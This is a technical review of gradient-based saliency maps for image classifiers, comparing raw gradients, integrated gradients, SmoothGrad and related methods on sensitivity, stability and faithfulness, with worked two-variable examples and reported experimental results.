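# Trade-offs among sensitivity, faithfulness and minimality in gradient-based saliency methods

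## Input gradients as saliency maps, and why they look noisy

An image classifier takes the pixel values of a picture, computes a number for each class on a fixed list, such as "gazelle" or "fireboat", and predicts the class with the highest number. Most classifiers are now neural networks with millions of learned weights, and a person who reads those weights learns very little about why a particular photograph was classified as a gazelle. A saliency map is one attempt to explain such a prediction. It gives each pixel (or, for other kinds of data, each input feature) a score meant to show how much it matters to the output for that image. Viewers usually see the map as a second picture, bright where the scores are large.

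Gradient-based saliency methods score each pixel using derivatives, which neural network training software already computes. Ideally, the resulting map tracks how the model responds to changes in the input (input sensitivity), describes the model accurately (faithfulness), and leaves out unnecessary pixels (minimality). The simplest map, the raw gradient, is exact about how the output responds to very small changes in each pixel, but it gives weight to many pixels that look irrelevant to people. Much of the later work in the field tries to fix this.

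### The raw gradient and two relatives

A class score, or logit, is the number the network computes for a class. Most classifiers then turn the logits into probabilities with the softmax function, which divides the exponential of each score by the sum of all the exponentials. Saliency work usually uses the logit instead of the probability. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) gave the reason when describing a related technique that generates an image to fit a class. The probability of a class can rise merely because the scores of the other classes fall. A recent survey, *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), also uses logits.

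Write S(x) for the score of one fixed class on the image x, whose pixel values are x₁, …, xₙ. The raw gradient is the list of partial derivatives

gᵢ(x) = ∂S(x)/∂xᵢ.

Simonyan and colleagues motivated it with a linear model. If S(x) = w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b, then the size of wᵢ is a fair measure of how much pixel i counts. A deep network is far from linear, but close to a given image x⁰ its first-order Taylor expansion is linear:

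S(x) ≈ S(x⁰) + Σᵢ gᵢ(x⁰) · (xᵢ − x⁰ᵢ).

So for small changes to this one image, the gradient acts like the weights of a linear model. A small change to a pixel with a large derivative changes the score a lot. To draw the map, Simonyan and colleagues took the absolute value of each derivative and, for colour images, kept the largest value across each pixel's red, green and blue channels. The computation takes one backward pass through the network.

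The map does carry information about where the object is. The same group built an object-locating procedure on it and entered the 2013 ImageNet localisation challenge, reaching a top-5 error of 46.4% with a network trained only on image labels, without object positions. The fully supervised winner had 29.9%. Some of the procedure's accuracy came from colour segmentation, which filled in the object from the map's brightest pixels, and the published maps were already averages over ten cropped and mirrored versions of each image.

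A common variant, gradient times input, multiplies each derivative by the pixel's own value, giving xᵢ · ∂S(x)/∂xᵢ. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona et al., 2017) explains the difference with two investments. Suppose capital in ten years is C = 1.05x₁ + 10x₂, and someone has put $100,000 into the first investment and $1,000 into the second. The gradient is (1.05, 10), which ranks the second investment first and shows where the next dollar should go. Gradient times input is (105,000, 10,000), which ranks the first investment first because it contributed more of the final $115,000. The paper calls the gradient a local score and gradient times input a global one. The two coincide only in special cases, and a good deal of confusion about saliency maps comes from reading one as the other.

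Multiplying the gradient by the input gives every pixel coded as 0 a score of 0. If black is coded as 0, the map for a black ball on a white background can never highlight the ball. *SmoothGrad* (Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues, 2017) points this out and adds that such maps may look sharper partly because of edges in the photograph itself.

Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, introduced, makes the comparison point explicit. The user picks a baseline x′, an input that stands for the absence of any signal; for images this is often an all-black picture. The method then moves in a straight line from the baseline to the actual image, adds up the gradients on the way, and scales by how far each pixel has travelled:

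IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂S/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα.

In practice a finite sum replaces the integral. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 evenly spaced points usually bring it within 5%, although a translation network needed 100 to 1,000. The scores have a property called completeness, which follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus:

Σᵢ IGᵢ(x) = S(x) − S(x′).

The pixels' shares add up exactly to the change in the output between baseline and image, so if the computed sum differs from that change, too few points were used.

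Completeness does not determine which baseline to use. Sarpong and Commey list the zero vector, the population mean, samples from the training data and blurred copies of the image as common choices, and each can produce a different map. Sundararajan and colleagues want a baseline with a score near zero, but warn that this is not enough. An adversarial image, which has a tiny perturbation built to fool the network, can also have a zero score, and the map would then show artefacts of the perturbation.

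### Saturation

The case for integrated gradients rests largely on a failure of the raw gradient that fits in one line. Take a network with one input and one ReLU (rectified linear unit, the function ReLU(z) = max(z, 0)):

f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x).

Suppose a function of one input x rises with slope 1 from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1, then stays flat. At x = 2 the output is 1, and the rise from 0 is due entirely to x, but the gradient is 0, and so is gradient times input. Integrated gradients with a baseline of 0 averages the gradient over the path from 0 to 2. The slope is 1 on the first half and 0 on the second, so the attribution is 2 × ½ = 1, the full rise.

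This flattening is called saturation. It explains why a map can give low values to features that produced the score, but it does less to explain high values elsewhere. Saturation and visual noise are better treated as separate problems, because correcting for saturation does not remove the noise. Ancona and colleagues compared several methods on Inception V3, a large image network, including integrated gradients, which is designed to address saturation. Every gradient-based map varied more from pixel to pixel than maps made by covering parts of the image with a grey patch.

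### Why the gradient of a ReLU network jumps

Raw gradient maps look noisy, and the textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) still describes them that way. Bright specks are scattered over both the object and the background, and they only roughly match the regions a person would pick out. The noise comes partly from how these networks compute.

In a network with a single hidden layer, the score for an image x is S(x) = Σₖ vₖ · ReLU(wₖ·x + bₖ). Unit k is on when wₖ·x + bₖ is positive, and the gradient of S is the sum of vₖwₖ over the units that are on. While no unit switches on or off, the gradient is constant and the score changes linearly with x. When the image crosses the boundary where unit k switches on, the gradient jumps by vₖwₖ, but the score remains continuous because the unit's output is zero at the boundary.

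Deeper networks behave the same way because a composition of piecewise linear functions is also piecewise linear, as *On the Number of Linear Regions of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020) explains. The space of images is divided into regions, and within each region the network is exactly a linear function plus a constant. *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* (2019) proves that images that produce the same pattern of on and off units form a convex region, and that the gradient generically differs between most of these regions. The boundaries are also close to the inputs, and *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks* (2019) reports that the average distance from an input to the nearest boundary in a freshly initialised network shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of neurons.

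Jumps in the gradient need not look like noise, however. If neighbouring linear pieces of the network have similar slopes, the gradient changes little at each jump. In *The Shattered Gradients Problem*, Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017) studied networks with one input, one output and 200 ReLUs in each hidden layer, computing the derivative at 256 evenly spaced points between −2 and 2. With one hidden layer, the derivative varied but nearby points had similar values. With 24 layers, it looked like white noise, with almost no relation between one point and the next. They proved that, for typical pairs of inputs, the correlation between gradients falls as 1/2ᴸ, where L is the number of layers. Skip connections, which carry a layer's input past the layer and add it to the output, slow the decay to roughly 1/√L when combined with batch normalisation, a standard rescaling of the values inside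 the network.

All of this holds at initialisation, and Balduzzi and colleagues expect the shattering to lessen during training. So the result makes noisy gradients unsurprising in a deep network, but it doesn't show how much of the noise remains after training.

### Three accounts of the noise

Smilkov and colleagues conjecture that the noise in a saliency map comes from local fluctuations in the score that have no bearing on the decision. As evidence from a trained classifier, they took one image, added a little random noise with a standard deviation of 0.01, and followed the derivatives for one pixel's red, green and blue values along the straight line from the original image to the noisy copy. The two images look identical to a human, and the network classified every image on the line correctly, yet the derivatives varied widely, even as a share of the largest derivative in the whole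 gradient. If they are right, the gradient at any single point is less informative than an average over its neighbourhood, which is why SmoothGrad averages the gradients at many noisy copies of the image. The evidence is thin because it covers only one pixel on one short line, and they leave open the possibility that the scattered pixels are central to how the network decides.

Kim, Seo and colleagues (2019), in *Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?*, objected that a family of methods had been built on this and similar hypotheses without anyone verifying them, and proposed another. A pixel gets a nonzero gradient only if some chain of active units connects it to the output. They argue that ordinary training does not switch off units that respond to irrelevant features, so those features pass through the ReLUs and show up in the map. To test this, they replaced the top left corner of every training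 image in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, with a 10 × 10 patch of random pixel values. The patch was the same in every image, so it could not help distinguish the classes, and test accuracy barely changed. The trained network's saliency maps were still nonzero on the patch.

The experiment by Kim and colleagues shows that networks respond to features that carry no information about the class, which is the first half of the hypothesis. It does not establish their conclusion that saliency maps can be untruthful. The patch is irrelevant to the task, but the gradient describes the network, which was not trained to ignore the patch because the patch never varied during training. Changing those pixels slightly would move the score just as the gradient indicates.

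Kim and colleagues also tested real backgrounds. In 100 correctly classified images, they blanked out the internal activations belonging to either the object or the background. Removing the object's activations lowered the correct class's score, relative to the closest competing class, much more than removing the background's did. Yet the network seemed to pass on both kinds of feature about equally often. They judged this by looking at pictures of the activations and left the counting to later work. They also saw that background gradients were small near the output but grew layer by layer on the way back to the pixels. They add that their patch result does not mean all noise is irrelevant.

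Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025) argue in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations* that the grain in the map reflects the network's real reliance on fine detail, a possibility that Smilkov and colleagues left open. ReLUs let the score change sharply, sometimes in response to individual pixels. An informal version of their theorem links these sharp changes to the fine grain in the gradient for data such as photographs, where neighbouring pixels resemble each other. Networks they trained with a smoothed ReLU had less of this grain. If they are right, a less noisy map of the original network hides some of the detail the network relies on.

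In both the first and third accounts, the score has sharp small-scale structure and the gradient picks it up. They differ on whether the network's predictions depend on that structure, and the evidence for neither account settles this. Correct classification all along one short line fits the view that the small fluctuations don't affect predictions, but it is only one line. The smoothed networks show that ReLUs produce graininess, but they are different networks, so their calmer gradients leave open whether the original needed its fine detail. The mechanism that Kim and colleagues describe could operate alongside either. It is still unclear which of the three accounts is right, and more than one may be true of the same map.

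### A two-variable example

A function with only two inputs is enough to reproduce the difficulty without any network at all:

f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ + 0.1 sin(20x₂), at the origin (0, 0).

The partial derivatives are 1 and 2 cos(20x₂), so the raw gradient at the origin is (1, 2), which ranks x₂ first with twice the weight of x₁. But because the sine stays between −1 and 1, changing x₂ can never shift the output by more than 0.1 from its value at the origin, whereas changing x₁ can shift it by any amount. The derivative for x₂ also changes quickly, falling to 0 by the time x₂ reaches 0.079 and to −2 at 0.157, while the derivative for x₁ is 1 everywhere.

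Gradient times input returns (0, 0) here because both inputs are zero, which is also why it gives black pixels zero attribution. Integrated gradients from the baseline (−1, −1) gives about (1, 0.09), which attributes far more to x₁ than to x₂ and adds up to the change in f, as completeness requires. The second number depends on where the baseline falls on the sine wave, and would be exactly 0 if the baseline were (−1, −π/20).

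This doesn't make the raw gradient wrong. If both variables move the same distance from the origin, x₂ changes the output more than x₁ for steps shorter than about 0.095, and x₁ changes it more for longer steps.

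## What input sensitivity means

Which variable matters more in the two-variable example depends on how far the inputs move, so a question about sensitivity must specify a step size. Papers also disagree on what the word means. Some call a map sensitive when it responds to what the model uses, which is good, while others call it sensitive when it changes although the image barely has, which is usually bad. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (Subhash, Chen and colleagues, 2022) collects the formulas researchers use for such properties and shows that what one paper calls robustness, another may call stability or even fidelity. Readers therefore need to know which formula was used to interpret a claim that a method "improves sensitivity".

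### Tracking what moves the output

Input sensitivity is most usefully defined as how closely a saliency map matches the model's responses to changes in its input. A sensitive map gives weight only to features that affect the output when changed. Higher sensitivity is better. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a case study on breast MRI, uses the term faithfulness for almost the same requirement, that an explanation should identify every image region that substantially influences the output and no others.

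*Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) turns the idea into checks that a program can run. Write aⱼ for the score that the map gives feature j, and eⱼ for a step of length 1 in that feature alone. If |aⱼ| > |aₖ|, then changing feature j should move the output more than changing feature k by the same amount t:

|f(x + t·eⱼ) − f(x)| > |f(x + t·eₖ) − f(x)|.

Changing a feature whose score is close to zero should leave the prediction roughly where it was.

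In the two-variable example, f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ + 0.1 sin(20x₂), the raw gradient at the origin passes the first check for steps shorter than about 0.095 and fails it for longer ones. A map can therefore have input sensitivity at some step sizes but not others, so anyone who reports the property should give the range over which it holds.

Changing one feature at a time also misses redundancy. Take f(x₁, x₂) = max(x₁, x₂) at the point (1, 1). Lowering either variable alone leaves the output at 1, so a map that scores both at zero passes the near-zero check for downward steps, even though the output depends only on these two variables. Photographs have a lot of this redundancy. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019) point out in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations* that deleting scattered pixels loses very little information when the surrounding pixels remain.

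### The sensitivity axioms

Sundararajan and colleagues avoided the choice of step size by comparing the input with a baseline. They turned to axioms because none of the empirical tests they could think of separated a faulty saliency method from a misbehaving model or from artefacts of altering the data. Two of their axioms share a name. For an input x and a baseline x′:

- Sensitivity(a): if x and x′ differ only in feature i, and f(x) ≠ f(x′), then aᵢ ≠ 0.
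- Sensitivity(b): if f does not depend on feature i at all, then aᵢ = 0.

A method either satisfies these or it doesn't, and it should satisfy both.

The raw gradient satisfies Sensitivity(b), since the derivative with respect to an unused feature is zero everywhere. It violates Sensitivity(a) under saturation, as on the flat part of 1 − ReLU(1 − x), and can also violate it at an isolated point where the derivative is zero. In the running example, moving x₂ alone from the origin to π/40 (about 0.079), where the sine wave reaches its first peak, raises the output by 0.1, but the derivative with respect to x₂ is 0 there. Integrated gradients attributes the full 0.1 to x₂.

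Guided backpropagation and deconvolutional networks, which alter the backward pass, also violate Sensitivity(a) because they pass a signal back only through ReLUs that are on at the input. The counterexamples show that the raw gradient violates Sensitivity(a) too, although Sarpong and Commey list it in one remark among the methods that satisfy the axiom. Elsewhere in the same survey, they say the raw gradient satisfies only Sensitivity(b).

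Both axioms are weak. Sensitivity(a) applies only when a single feature differs from the baseline, and a photograph differs from an all-black picture in thousands of pixels. Completeness applies to such a pair, but as Sarpong and Commey note, it guarantees only that at least one feature gets a nonzero score. Sensitivity(a) also sets no minimum size for the score. If changing one pixel changes the class score by 10, a map that gives that pixel a score of 0.001 still satisfies the axiom.

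Sundararajan and colleagues give an example in which the axioms don't determine a single attribution. Let f(x₁, x₂) = min(x₁, x₂), with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 3). Integrated gradients assigns the whole rise of 1 to x₁ because x₁ is the smaller variable all along the path. The Shapley-Shubik method, which switches the variables from baseline to input one at a time and averages over the possible orders, assigns ½ to each. Both methods satisfy both sensitivity axioms and completeness, and Sundararajan and colleagues consider it somewhat subjective to prefer one answer. The step-by-step check from *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* favors the integrated gradients answer, at least for small steps, because lowering x₁ from 1 lowers the output at once, while x₂ can fall from 3 to 1 without any effect.

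Sensitivity(b) applies only to features that never affect the function's output, so it doesn't rule out the nonzero scores that Kim and colleagues found on their patch of random pixels.

### Max-sensitivity

Max-sensitivity describes how the map itself changes when the input does. Yeh and colleagues define it for a map Φ(f, x) and a radius r as

SENS_MAX(Φ, f, x, r) = max over all y with ‖y − x‖ ≤ r of ‖Φ(f, y) − Φ(f, x)‖.

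Input sensitivity is the largest change in the saliency map that any input within distance r of the original can cause. Lower values are better and mean that the map is more stable.

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola's earlier measure (2018) divides the change in the map by the distance ‖y − x‖ before taking the maximum. For the raw gradient of a ReLU network, this ratio can grow without limit. The slope of 1 − ReLU(1 − x) drops from 1 to 0 at x = 1, so two points 0.002 apart on either side of the kink give a ratio of 500, and two points 0.0002 apart give 5,000. Max-sensitivity stays at 1 however close the points are. Yeh and colleagues prefer max-sensitivity partly for this reason and partly because random sampling can estimate it. But a sampled maximum can only be too low, and in a space with thousands of dimensions random samples may miss the worst direction.

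In the running example, moving x₂ from 0 to 0.1 changes the raw gradient from (1, 2) to about (1, −0.83). This change has length 2.83, while the original gradient has length 2.24. No other point within 0.1 of the origin changes the gradient more, so the max-sensitivity for r = 0.1 is also 2.83. For any radius of at least 0.157, the max-sensitivity is 4.

Yeh and colleagues measured an average max-sensitivity of 0.86 for the raw gradient and 0.23 for SmoothGrad on MNIST, a collection of small images of handwritten digits. They also tested both maps multiplied by the difference between image and baseline. With this multiplication, SmoothGrad reduced average max-sensitivity from 1.16 to 0.59 on ImageNet but left it at 1.15 on CIFAR-10.

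A constant map, identical for every image, has a max-sensitivity of 0, the best possible value, but carries no information about the model or the image. Yeh and colleagues raise this objection themselves and call such a map vacuous. A less obvious weakness is that multiplying every score by 0.01 divides max-sensitivity by 100, although the map looks the same once a program rescales it for display. Values for different methods are therefore comparable only if the maps are on a common scale.

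Still, some stability is desirable, because people tend to assume that an explanation of one image also holds for another that looks the same. Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2019) showed that an attacker can exploit this assumption by altering an image imperceptibly so that the map changes greatly but the predicted label does not. More recently, *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (2026) penalises methods whose maps vary sharply under small, non-adversarial perturbations.

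"Stability" is also ambiguous. *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (Conti, Parafita and Brando, 2026) uses it for variation between repeated runs of one method on one input, and measures how many of the top-ranked features keep clearly separate scores from run to run. This matters for methods that draw random samples. The raw gradient has no random step, so it would score perfectly on this measure even though its max-sensitivity can be very high.

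### The input-shift test

Max-sensitivity compares two inputs to one model. Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods*, compared two models instead, which they built to behave identically on shifted data. They trained a network with three layers of 1,024 ReLUs each on MNIST, with pixel values between 0 and 1. They then subtracted 1 from every pixel, so that values ran from −1 to 0, and made a second network that cancels the shift. If m is the shift, a first-layer unit with weights w and bias b₁ gets the new bias

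b₂ = b₁ − w·m.

The unit then receives w·(x + m) + b₁ − w·m = w·x + b₁, as before. All later activations, the outputs, the gradients and the accuracy of 98.3% are also the same. Kindermans and colleagues argue that the saliency map should be the same too, a requirement they call input invariance.

Gradient times input can change when the input is shifted by a constant, even if the model's bias is adjusted to keep the output the same. For example, if the first model is f₁(x) = 3x and its input is a single pixel with value 0.8, the output and gradient times input are both 2.4. Subtracting 1 from the pixel value gives −0.2, and the second model, f₂(x) = 3x + 3, offsets this shift, so the output is still 2.4. The gradient is 3 in both models, but gradient times input is now −0.6.

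The results on MNIST were as follows.

| Method | Same map after subtracting 1 from every pixel? |
|---|---|
| Raw gradient, guided backpropagation, PatternNet | Yes |
| Gradient times input | No |
| Integrated gradients, all-zero baseline | No |
| Integrated gradients, black-image baseline | Yes |
| Deep Taylor decomposition, zero reference point | No |
| Deep Taylor decomposition, PatternAttribution reference point | Yes |

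Deep Taylor decomposition splits the output score into shares and passes them back layer by layer, relative to a reference point. PatternAttribution derives that point from the covariance of the data, which doesn't change when a constant is added to every input. SmoothGrad got the same pass or fail result as the method it averaged.

The black baseline passed because Kindermans and colleagues defined it as the lowest pixel value in the data, which shifts with the data. It failed when they instead shifted the data by adding an image of a checkered box. They then designed a shift m to make gradient times input return a target map ŝ for a given digit. They set m = ŝ / (∂f₁/∂x) − x at each pixel and limited the shift to ±0.3 so that the digit stayed visible. When the target was a hand-drawn cat, a cat appeared in the digit's map under gradient times input, integrated gradients with either baseline,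 and deep Taylor decomposition with a zero reference point.

Integrated gradients fails the test partly because the baseline keeps the same numerical value when the image is shifted. An all-zero baseline is a black picture when pixel values run from 0 to 1, but a white one when they run from −1 to 0. The two maps therefore compare the digit with different pictures and should differ. If the baseline shifts along with the image, from x′ to x′ + m, integrated gradients gives exactly the same map for any m, including the cat image. The test is therefore evidence against choosing a baseline by its numerical value without considering what it looks like under the encoding in use. Kindermans and colleagues acknowledge that normalising the data to undo the shift would fix many methods, but they don't regard this as a general solution, because other transformations could still cause the problem. Gradient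 times input has no baseline to correct, and its dependence on the encoding is a real defect.

### When the map should change

The input-shift test keeps the model's behaviour fixed by construction, so any change in the map comes from the method. With two neighbouring images in one model, the model's behaviour may also change. Subhash and colleagues distinguish the sensitivity of the model from the sensitivity of the explanation. A true explanation of a fast-changing model may have to change fast, although an explanation can also change faster than the model does. Yeh and colleagues raise the same point as an objection to reducing max-sensitivity, because doing so could make the map less faithful to the model and closer to a constant map.

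The change of 2.83 in the running example reflects a reversal in the model's response to x₂. A small increase in x₂ raises the output at the origin but lowers it at x₂ = 0.1, so a map that is faithful to the gradient at each point has to change sign between them. This jump can seem unexplained to someone looking only at the output, which rises by just 0.09 between the two points. A steadier map would be wrong about the gradient at one or both points, though it might still describe correctly how little x₂ matters over larger changes.

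The saliency map should therefore change about as much as the behaviour it describes, so max-sensitivity should not be made as low as possible. The difficulty is measuring that behaviour.

### Relative stability

In *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations*, Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues (2022) argue that an explanation should change if the network reaches the same label through different internal representations (the values in its hidden layer), and they tried to build this into their measure of stability. They trained a small network on two-dimensional points arranged in circles and slightly perturbed some test points. The perturbed points kept their predicted labels, but some of their internal representations moved far from where they had been and resembled those of the other class.

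Write eₓ for the map at x. The numerator of each of their measures is the percentage change in the map,

‖(eₓ − eₓ′) / eₓ‖,

where the division is feature by feature. Relative input stability divides this by the percentage change in the input, ‖(x − x′) / x‖. Relative representation stability divides it by the percentage change in the internal representation. Relative output stability divides it by the plain change in the logits, ‖h(x) − h(x′)‖. A small constant ε replaces any denominator smaller than ε. The score is the largest ratio over nearby inputs x′ with the same predicted label, and despite the names, a high value means an unstable map.

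Using a percentage change in the numerator solves the scale problem, since multiplying every score by 0.01 no longer affects the result. The output and representation denominators also account for changes in the map that come from changes in the model's output or representation, which max-sensitivity cannot do. In the running example, moving x₂ from 0 to 0.1 changes the map by 142% and the output by 0.091, which gives a relative output ratio of about 15.6. If the output had changed ten times as much, the same change in the map would have given a ratio one tenth as large.

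In other cases, though, the output is a poor proxy for behaviour. If x₂ moves to π/20 (about 0.157) instead, the raw gradient becomes (1, −2), so the response to x₂ has fully reversed, but the output returns to exactly 0. The denominator shrinks to ε, and with ε = 0.001 the ratio is 2,000. The raw gradient therefore scores very badly even though it correctly shows that the slope changed sign. Internal representations may reflect changes that don't appear in the output, but someone has to choose the layer, and two networks that compute the same function can have different representations and therefore different scores for identical maps.

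Percentage changes are also unreliable near zero. The relative input measure is undefined at the origin, where both inputs are 0, and for any image with pixels coded as 0. Zero scores in a map cause the same problem in the numerator, where the formula has no constant to prevent division by zero. *A Formal Methodological Framework for Auditing Robustness and Fidelity in Explainable AI* (2026) uses a different stability score, which is undefined when a map is zero everywhere, and solves this by adding 10⁻¹⁰ to each feature's score. This works because the method then rescales each map to sum to 1. In a percentage change, the same constant would turn a move from 0 to 1 into a ratio of ten billion.

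Agarwal and colleagues applied their measures to three tabular datasets on credit risk, bail decisions and income, using 100 test points from each and 50 perturbed copies of every point. They compared the raw gradient, gradient times input, integrated gradients, SmoothGrad and two methods that don't use gradients, LIME and SHAP, with random scores as a control. SmoothGrad was the most stable on the output and representation measures, by 12.7% on average. Every method had a lower median on relative input stability than on the other two measures, but the measures have different denominators, so this doesn't show that maps are steadier with respect to inputs. These tabular results also don't show whether the ranking holds for images.

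A constant map with nonzero scores has a numerator of 0, so even with the divisions it gets a perfect result on relative output and representation stability, just as it does on max-sensitivity. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) reports relative output stability alongside a separate faithfulness score, which measures how the output changes after removing the pixels that the map ranks highest. A map that gives every pixel the same score doesn't rank them, so it would have no advantage on the faithfulness score.

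## What a saliency map can be faithful to

A score based on removing pixels compares a saliency map with the network's output on altered images. The raw gradient describes the network at the unaltered image, so it can be exactly right there and still score badly. Calling a map faithful is therefore unclear without specifying what it is faithful to, and researchers use the word in at least four different senses.

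### Four targets

The narrowest target a saliency map can be faithful to is the model's gradient at the exact input, which the raw gradient matches by definition. A broader target is the model's output over a range of input changes, such as every shift of up to 0.1 or the removal of any square patch of pixels. Some uses need only the ranking of features by importance, so the sizes of the scores don't matter. A map may also be meant to show which features the model has learned to rely on, for instance whether a trained network uses a picture or the caption printed beside it.

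At the origin, the raw gradient of f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ + 0.1 sin(20x₂) is (1, 2). It accurately describes how f responds to very small changes in the inputs, but using it to predict the effect of increasing x₂ by 1 gives a change of 2, twenty times the largest change that moving x₂ alone from the origin can produce.

Yeh and colleagues tested saliency maps on two networks, knowing which part of the input each one relied on. Each input had a photograph of a bird or a frog in one half and a caption in the other. They trained the first network on data in which photograph and caption always agreed, and it relied on the photograph. For the second, they replaced the photograph with one of another class 60% of the time, and it relied on the caption, scoring 98% when given the caption alone. Sixteen people then looked at saliency maps and guessed which half the network was using. They were right 47% of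 the time with the raw gradient, 50% with SmoothGrad and 53% with integrated gradients, where chance is 50%. With a fourth map, built to predict what happens when either half of the image changes, they were right 88% of the time.

The raw gradient still gave the correct derivative for every pixel in those images, including pixels that play almost no part in the decision. The study collected only 32 answers per method, and the winning map had an advantage because its perturbations matched the question participants had to answer.

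A model's learned reliance on a feature also differs from that feature's relationship to the correct answer. Suppose one sensor, x₁, reads y + d, where y is the quantity of interest and d is an unrelated disturbance, and a second sensor, x₂, reads only d. The model x₁ − x₂ recovers y exactly. It needs the second sensor even though that sensor has no statistical association with y. *Explainable AI needs formalization* calls such features suppressors and lists the raw gradient, integrated gradients, LIME and SHAP among the methods that give them weight. That weight describes the model correctly and misleads only readers who take the map as a description of the data.

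### Infidelity

Infidelity, which Yeh and colleagues introduced, measures how well a map predicts the output over a chosen range of input changes. For a map Φ it is

INFD(Φ, f, x) = E over I ~ μ of [ (I · Φ(f, x) − (f(x) − f(x − I)))² ].

Here I is a perturbation, with one entry for each feature, and x − I is the altered input. The person running the test chooses μ, the distribution of perturbations. The product I · Φ multiplies each feature's change by its score and sums the results to give the output change that the map predicts. The actual change is f(x) − f(x − I). Infidelity is the squared difference between the two, averaged over the perturbations, so a map that always predicts correctly has an infidelity of 0.

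For the raw gradient in the running example, a perturbation of 0.01 in x₂ gives a predicted change of 0.02 and an actual change of 0.0199. A perturbation of 0.5 gives a predicted change of 1, an actual change of about −0.05, and a squared error of 1.11.

The formula uses the scores as slopes. Scores in maps such as gradient times input are already multiplied by the size of the change, so Yeh and colleagues evaluate these maps separately.

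### The map with the least infidelity

Finding the map with the lowest infidelity is a least-squares problem, the same one as fitting a linear model to the output changes. Setting the derivative of the average error with respect to Φ to zero gives

Φ* = (E[I Iᵀ])⁻¹ · E[I · (f(x) − f(x − I))].

The matrix E[I Iᵀ] holds the average product of every pair of entries of I, and the formula requires it to be invertible. Because integrated gradients add up to the output change, Yeh and colleagues can also write Φ* as a weighted average of integrated gradients over the perturbations.

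Different choices of μ turn this one formula into well-known methods:

- If each perturbation changes a single feature by ε, then Φ* approaches the raw gradient as ε goes to 0.
- If each perturbation sets a single feature to 0, then Φ*ᵢ · xᵢ is the drop in output when feature i alone goes to 0. This is occlusion, the method of covering one part of the input at a time.
- If each perturbation sets a random subset of k of the d features to 0, with probability proportional to (d − 1) / (C(d, k) · k · (d − k)), where C(d, k) is the number of such subsets, then Φ*ᵢ · xᵢ is the Shapley value, the average over orders that the Shapley-Shubik method computes. The formula divides by zero when k = d, and implementations handle that case by requiring the scores to add up to the full change.

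These maps can disagree. For min(x₁, x₂) at (1, 3), the raw gradient is (1, 0). Occlusion gives both variables a score of 1, because setting either one to 0 lowers the output from 1 to 0. The Shapley values are ½ and ½, as before. Dividing each occlusion or Shapley score by the value of its variable turns it into a slope. The table below gives the infidelity of each map under three sets of perturbations, with every perturbation in a set equally likely.

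| Map, as slopes | Lower one variable by 0.1 | Set one variable to 0 | Set x₁, x₂ or both to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw gradient (1, 0) | 0 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| Occlusion (1, 0.33) | 0.0006 | 0 | 0.33 |
| Shapley values (0.5, 0.17) | 0.0014 | 0.25 | 0.17 |

Each map scores best in one column. In the last column, slopes of (0.67, 0.22) would score even better, at 0.11, because Shapley values are optimal only under their own weighting of the subsets.

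So which map counts as faithful depends on the perturbation distribution, and changing only the distribution's scale can change the result. If the perturbations in the running example are Gaussian with standard deviation σ, the map with the least infidelity gives x₁ a weight of 1 and x₂ a weight of 2 · exp(−200σ²). The weight on x₂ is 1.85 at σ = 0.02 and 0.27 at σ = 0.1, and x₁ has the larger weight once σ exceeds about 0.059.

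The experiments also show that which map has the lowest infidelity depends on the perturbation. Yeh and colleagues designed one new map to minimise infidelity when the perturbation replaces the image with a noisy baseline. On MNIST it scored 0.51 under that perturbation, against 4.12 for the raw gradient and 2.75 for integrated gradients. Another new map, designed for the removal of square patches, scored 2.27 on CIFAR-10, against 5.78 for SHAP, which estimates Shapley values. When they switched to SHAP's own distribution of subsets, SHAP had the lowest infidelity. They say they expected the new maps to score best, since each optimises the measure used to score it.

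Later papers also report infidelity, but they compute it with different perturbations. *FRInGe* (2026) uses 50 Gaussian perturbations per image with a standard deviation of 0.02, and lists infidelity under local robustness. *Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks* (2025) replaces square patches and rescales each map to fit as well as possible before scoring it, so only the map's direction affects the score. It describes its results as faithfulness under that protocol. Infidelity scores from the two papers are therefore not comparable.

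A poor choice of μ can also make the test trivial. Suppose the only perturbation is the full difference between the image and a black baseline. Any map that adds up to the resulting change in the model's output then has an infidelity of 0, even if it assigns the entire change to one pixel in a corner, provided that pixel isn't black. Yeh and colleagues note that minimising infidelity in this case amounts to satisfying completeness.

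### Getting the order right

Even the order of the features depends on the comparison. DeYoung and colleagues proposed two measures for evaluating a selected set of input words in text classification. Sufficiency is the drop in the model's score when only the selected words remain, and a small drop is good. Comprehensiveness is the drop when those words are deleted, and a large drop is good.

Sufficiency and comprehensiveness can rank the same variables differently when some contribute only in combination, as x₂ and x₃ do in f = 2x₁ + 3x₂x₃. At (1, 1, 1) the output is 5, and removing a variable sets it to 0. Keeping only x₁ leaves an output of 2, while keeping only x₂ leaves 0, so x₁ ranks higher on sufficiency. Removing x₁ lowers the output to 3, while removing x₂ lowers it to 2, so x₂ ranks higher on comprehensiveness. The raw gradient, (2, 3, 3), matches the comprehensiveness ranking,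 and integrated gradients from a baseline of zero, (2, 1.5, 1.5), matches the sufficiency ranking.

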